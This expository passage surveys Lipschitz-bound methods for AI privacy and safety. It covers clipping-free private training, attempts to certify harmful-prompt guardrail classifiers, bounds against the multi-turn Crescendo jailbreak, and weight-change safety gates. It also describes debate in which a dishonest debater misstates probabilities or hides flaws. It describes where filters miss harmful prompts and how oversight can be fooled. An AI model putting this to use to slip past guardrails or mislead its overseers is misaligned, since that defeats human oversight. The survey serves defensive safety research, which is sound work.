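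Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, replaced clipping with a Lipschitz bound. They needed a bound with respect to the weights, which they derived from the bound with respect to the input. If a layer computes Wx, changing W by ΔW moves its output by at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖. The chain rule then limits the length of the gradient for each fully connected layer to the product of three numbers:

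- the Lipschitz constant of the loss;
- the product of the Lipschitz constants of all later layers;
- the largest possible length of the layer's input.

In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers without bias terms, the second number is at most 1, and the third is at most the length of the longest training input. The Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy at temperature 1 is √2. If such a network has four fully connected layers and no input is longer than 1, each layer's gradient has length at most √2, and the whole gradient has length at most √2·√4, or about 2.8. In a batch of 1,000 examples, one example therefore contributes at most 0.0028 to the average gradient. Convolutions add a factor that depends on the kernel size.

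At each training step, the program calculates these limits, adds noise proportional to them, updates the weights, and brings their spectral norms back to at most 1. The last step reveals nothing more about the data because it uses only the noisy weights.

A loose bound here makes the program add more noise than necessary, which reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 per layer, the noise in a deep network would obscure the gradient. Even with 1-Lipschitz layers, the bounds were far from tight. On CIFAR-10, actual gradients reached 30% to 50% of the bound in the last layer but less than 10% in layers further from the output.

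Béthune and colleagues compared their Lipschitz method with DP-SGD on nine tabular datasets at ε = 1. They measured AUROC, where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The two methods were within about one point of each other on seven datasets. The Lipschitz method was 7.8 points worse on one of the others and 8.3 points better on the other. It was faster on all nine, by factors of 1.2 to 14.

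The same networks also provide certified radii. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 20, at different temperatures in the loss.

| Temperature | Clean accuracy | CRA at 4/255 | CRA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.22 | 44.4% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.74 | 38.4% | 30.9% | 13.0% |
| 5.40 | 32.5% | 28.8% | 19.7% |

The robustness and privacy guarantees are both weak. The larger radius is less than half the usual 36/255, and at ε = 20 the privacy definition allows one example to make an outcome up to 485 million times as likely. Actual leakage was probably much smaller, since two standard attacks for detecting whether an image was in the training set had AUROCs between 50.0 and 59.8. But attacks can't rule out further leakage, and the stated ε also excludes any leakage from tuning the training settings on the private data.

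The networks in the speed tests had between 130,000 and two million parameters. Béthune and colleagues also trained one- and two-layer Lipschitz classifiers on the outputs of a larger pretrained image network, which they kept fixed. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters trained entirely with differential privacy, so private training at that scale does not require a Lipschitz architecture.

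Private training lowers factual accuracy at that scale too. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma averaged 39.5% factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. The models belong to different generations of Gemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

Che, Xu and Wu (2026), in *StraightDP*, used part of the idea in small transformers that generate images. Between blocks, they shortened any token vector longer than a fixed limit. This left the loss in public pretraining unchanged and improved accuracy when the privacy noise was strong. But they had no bound on the whole gradient, so their privacy guarantee still relied on clipping.

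A 1-Lipschitz network does not automatically provide privacy. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) bounds how much the output of a network that is 1-Lipschitz in its input could change if one example were missing from the training data. This bound is as large as the spread of the data, so noise proportional to it would hide almost everything. Differential privacy also does not restrict what a model does with information that appears in many training documents, so a private model can still give dangerous instructions.

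### Filters for harmful prompts

Many companies protect a language model with a guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens prompts and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifier outputs a single score, which makes it a more natural target for certification than the language model. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three such classifiers, which they built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

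Kezins and colleagues verified only the last layer. The transformer turns a prompt into a list of numbers h, and the last layer computes w·h + b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each transformer and drew a box around the resulting points, rotating the box to fit them closely. They then checked whether every point in the box would score above the threshold.

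The lowest score in a box is at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each coordinate with a negative weight is at the upper end. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and two harmful prompts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). For both, w·h + b equals 2, which gives a score of 0.88. But the box around them also contains (1, 4), where w·h + b is −2 and the score is only 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the box fails because the classifier flags both prompts but not every point in the box.

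Every configuration of boxes failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds tested, whether it used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of prompts. Attempts to turn the lowest-scoring points back into text also failed, so these points may not correspond to any prompt a person could write.

The large boxes were certain to contain counterexamples because they enclosed harmful prompts that the classifier missed. Some of the 10,000 harmful prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold. Running the classifier on those prompts is enough to find these failures. The test does show how misleading a small test set can be, because the Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts in a smaller set.

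A successful proof would also have covered little. For Llama, the large box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts not used to build it. Kezins and colleagues therefore fitted a probability distribution to the harmful points and calculated the share of it that scored above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. These percentages apply to points drawn at random from the fitted distribution, and an attacker does not choose prompts that way.

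A guarantee about text also needs a bound on the transformer between the text and the last layer. In principle, a small classifier with a Lipschitz bound on its whole computation could provide this. That is an inference from separate results, since no published guardrail appears to have such a bound. If one edit to the text can move h by at most B, it can change w·h + b by at most ‖w‖·B. A harmful prompt that exceeds the threshold by m before conversion to a score would then stay flagged after fewer than m/(‖w‖·B) edits. The guarantee would apply to actual texts and would not require a box around points inside the network.

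A guardrail suits this approach in one respect, because its operator mainly needs harmful prompts to stay flagged and can lower the threshold to get a larger certified radius. Suppose ‖w‖·B is 1 and w·h + b is 2.6 for a harmful prompt. With the threshold at 0, the certificate covers two edits. Lowering the threshold to −2 extends this to four edits, but the filter then also blocks every harmless prompt that scores between −2 and 0.

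The main difficulty is accuracy. LipsLev, the text classifier built for edit-distance certificates, lost about twenty points of accuracy on film reviews. A guardrail with a similar loss would miss more harmful prompts.

A developer could reduce this problem by running the bounded classifier alongside an ordinary one and blocking a prompt if either flags it. If the bounded classifier provably keeps flagging a prompt after small edits, the edited versions would be blocked regardless of the ordinary classifier's output. However, the pair would produce the false alarms of both classifiers, and the guarantee would still cover only small edits.

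### Conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. If a model stays safe with a probability of at least 95% on every turn, whatever happened on earlier turns, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten turns is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For fifty turns, it is about 8%. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that give a stronger guarantee.

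They represent a conversation as a point in an embedding space, part of which counts as safe. The margin is the distance from the current point to the unsafe part. Each turn moves the point, and their Lipschitz condition limits how far. The movement is at most

L_u·ε + L_r·η + d.

Here ε is the largest change an attacker can make to a message, and η is how far the model's response may differ from its usual one. L_u and L_r limit how strongly these changes move the conversation, and d is the largest movement in a normal turn. If the sum is smaller than the margin, the conversation stays safe as long as the response differs by no more than η.

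If the sum is larger, the method guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues call the bound vacuous in that case and say this happens in many practical settings. The condition also covers only one turn at a time, because each turn can use up part of the margin. For example, if the movement can be up to 0.3 per turn, a margin of 1 is enough for three turns but not four.

In their experiments, they therefore estimated the probabilities by sampling. They grouped 500 safe conversations into clusters and estimated how often a model stayed safe within and between clusters, using 100 samples per cluster. The table compares the resulting bounds with how often the models stayed safe under Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

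| Model | Reported bound, 5 turns | Safe under Crescendo, 5 turns | Reported bound, 10 turns | Safe under Crescendo, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

All the measured rates are above the bounds, but this does not confirm a guarantee. The theorem needs the worst case over every safe conversation and every permitted edit, which 100 random samples can easily miss. The formal claim covers only changes of up to five characters per message, so it does not apply to Crescendo. The tests also used a narrow definition of "safe", because the default detector looked for refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords.

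### Changes to a model's weights

Developers keep changing a model's weights after testing it. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, asks which changes they could accept without a new test. An imperfect check becomes unreliable over many changes. If it wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, it has less than a 1% chance of catching 500 unsafe changes in a row.

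His alternative is a "Lipschitz ball" around weights that have passed a full safety test. If the tested system has margin m, and L limits how fast its behaviour changes with the weights, every version within a distance of m/L is safe. The developer can then check a new version just by measuring how far its weights are from the tested ones. When training moves the weights outside the ball, the developer runs the full test again and draws a new ball around the current weights.

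The idea suits the small robot controllers on which Scrivens first tried it. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a target without its centre entering any of three circular obstacles, so safety was a precise condition and the margin was a physical distance. He reports analytical Lipschitz bounds for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, and none of the controllers he sampled inside the balls was unsafe.

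The analytical bounds became much looser as the controllers grew. At 240 parameters, the bound was 141, compared with an estimate of 11 from random perturbations. At 17,408 parameters, the bound was 6,533, the estimate was 8.5, and the radius had shrunk to 0.00003.

Scrivens had no proved bound for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, so he estimated the Lipschitz constant from small changes to the weights and multiplied it by five as a safety margin. He then fine-tuned about 1.26 million added parameters for 200 steps. Of these steps, 158 stayed inside the ball and needed no new safety test. The model passed all 42 tests he ran, but each test had only ten prompts.

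Under a stricter test of 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of the 49 times it was tested, and the final model was unsafe. It would have been safe if every accepted version had been inside a valid ball around a safe one, so either the estimated Lipschitz constant was too low or training had continued from a version that failed the test.

The margin appears to have been the share of test prompts that the model passed, since its final value was 0.98, or 49 out of 50. This share changes in jumps, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound its changes. A valid version would need a continuous quantity that determines each pass or fail, such as the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the tested prompts.

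### Debate between models

Lipschitz conditions also appear in research on debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer so that a person can judge work too long to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) assumes that the task under dispute is K-Lipschitz, not a neural network. It models the task as a procedure that repeatedly asks for human judgements and finally answers yes or no.

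Human judgements vary, so each question has a probability of a "yes". The procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing each of these probabilities by at most p changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K·p. A procedure that asks one question and repeats the answer has K = 1. Suppose instead that a contract passes only if people approve all of its 100 clauses. If each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99%, the contract's chance of passing falls from 100% to 37%, so K must be at least 63.

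The condition matters because a dishonest debater could misstate many probabilities by amounts too small to detect. In the protocol, one model works through the task and states a probability at each step. A second model can stop it at a step that looks wrong, and human judges check only that step. If K is large, small errors across many steps can change the final answer, so the judges have to measure the disputed probability more precisely.

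Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of judgements needed grows with K². For a task with T steps, the protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. The constants are also large, so with K = 1 the printed protocol needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

Replacing the debaters with Lipschitz networks would not make this condition true. Someone has to design the task so that its result doesn't depend too heavily on small differences in judgement. Even if the condition holds, a dishonest debater can present an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes as the obfuscated arguments problem.

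### Stability is not safety

The main objection is that even if a language model has a small proved Lipschitz bound, the resulting certificate can apply to a dangerous answer as easily as a safe one. Someone must first establish that the original answer is safe.

Long answers create a second difficulty because each token has its own margin. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the position with the smallest margin limits any certificate for the exact response. If each position independently has a 1% chance of being a near tie, a 500-token response has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one.

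Most near ties are harmless, such as one between "big" and "large", so a certificate for the exact words would be stricter than safety requires. A certificate for the meaning would be more useful, but it would need a formula that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

A guarantee about probabilities does not need a margin at every token. If a change to the prompt shifts the probability of any set of next tokens by at most q, whatever text comes before them, then the probability of any given kind of n-token response changes by at most n·q. To keep the total change below one percentage point over 500 tokens, q must be below 0.002 percentage points. Existing language models with enforced Lipschitz bounds, such as the one with a bound of 10^264, are far from meeting this requirement.

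Even a small enough q would guarantee safety only relative to the original prompt. If the original prompt leads to a harmful response 0.1% of the time, the altered prompt would do so at most 1.1% of the time. Measuring the 0.1% would still require sampling many responses and judging which are harmful.

### The case for certifying components

The best reply to these objections is to certify small parts of a system instead of the language model. A suitable part has a narrow job, inputs with a natural measure of distance, and a failure that a formula can describe. The robot that must avoid obstacles is a good example, because a collision is easy to define and it is easy to measure how close the robot came to one.

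Whether certifying one part of a system is enough depends on the property being certified. Béthune and colleagues trained a small classifier with a privacy guarantee on top of a larger, fixed image network. The image network needed no Lipschitz bound, because only the classifier learned from the private images. The same design would not certify the system against altered images, since the image network could amplify a tiny change before it reached the classifier.

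A certified part also protects the system only if nothing can bypass it. Suppose a language model sends movement commands to a robot arm through a small controller that provably rejects any command that would bring the arm too close to a person. The guarantee would hold whatever the language model wrote, provided the sensors located the person accurately enough and the arm accepted no other commands. The controller would not stop the model from giving that person dangerous advice.
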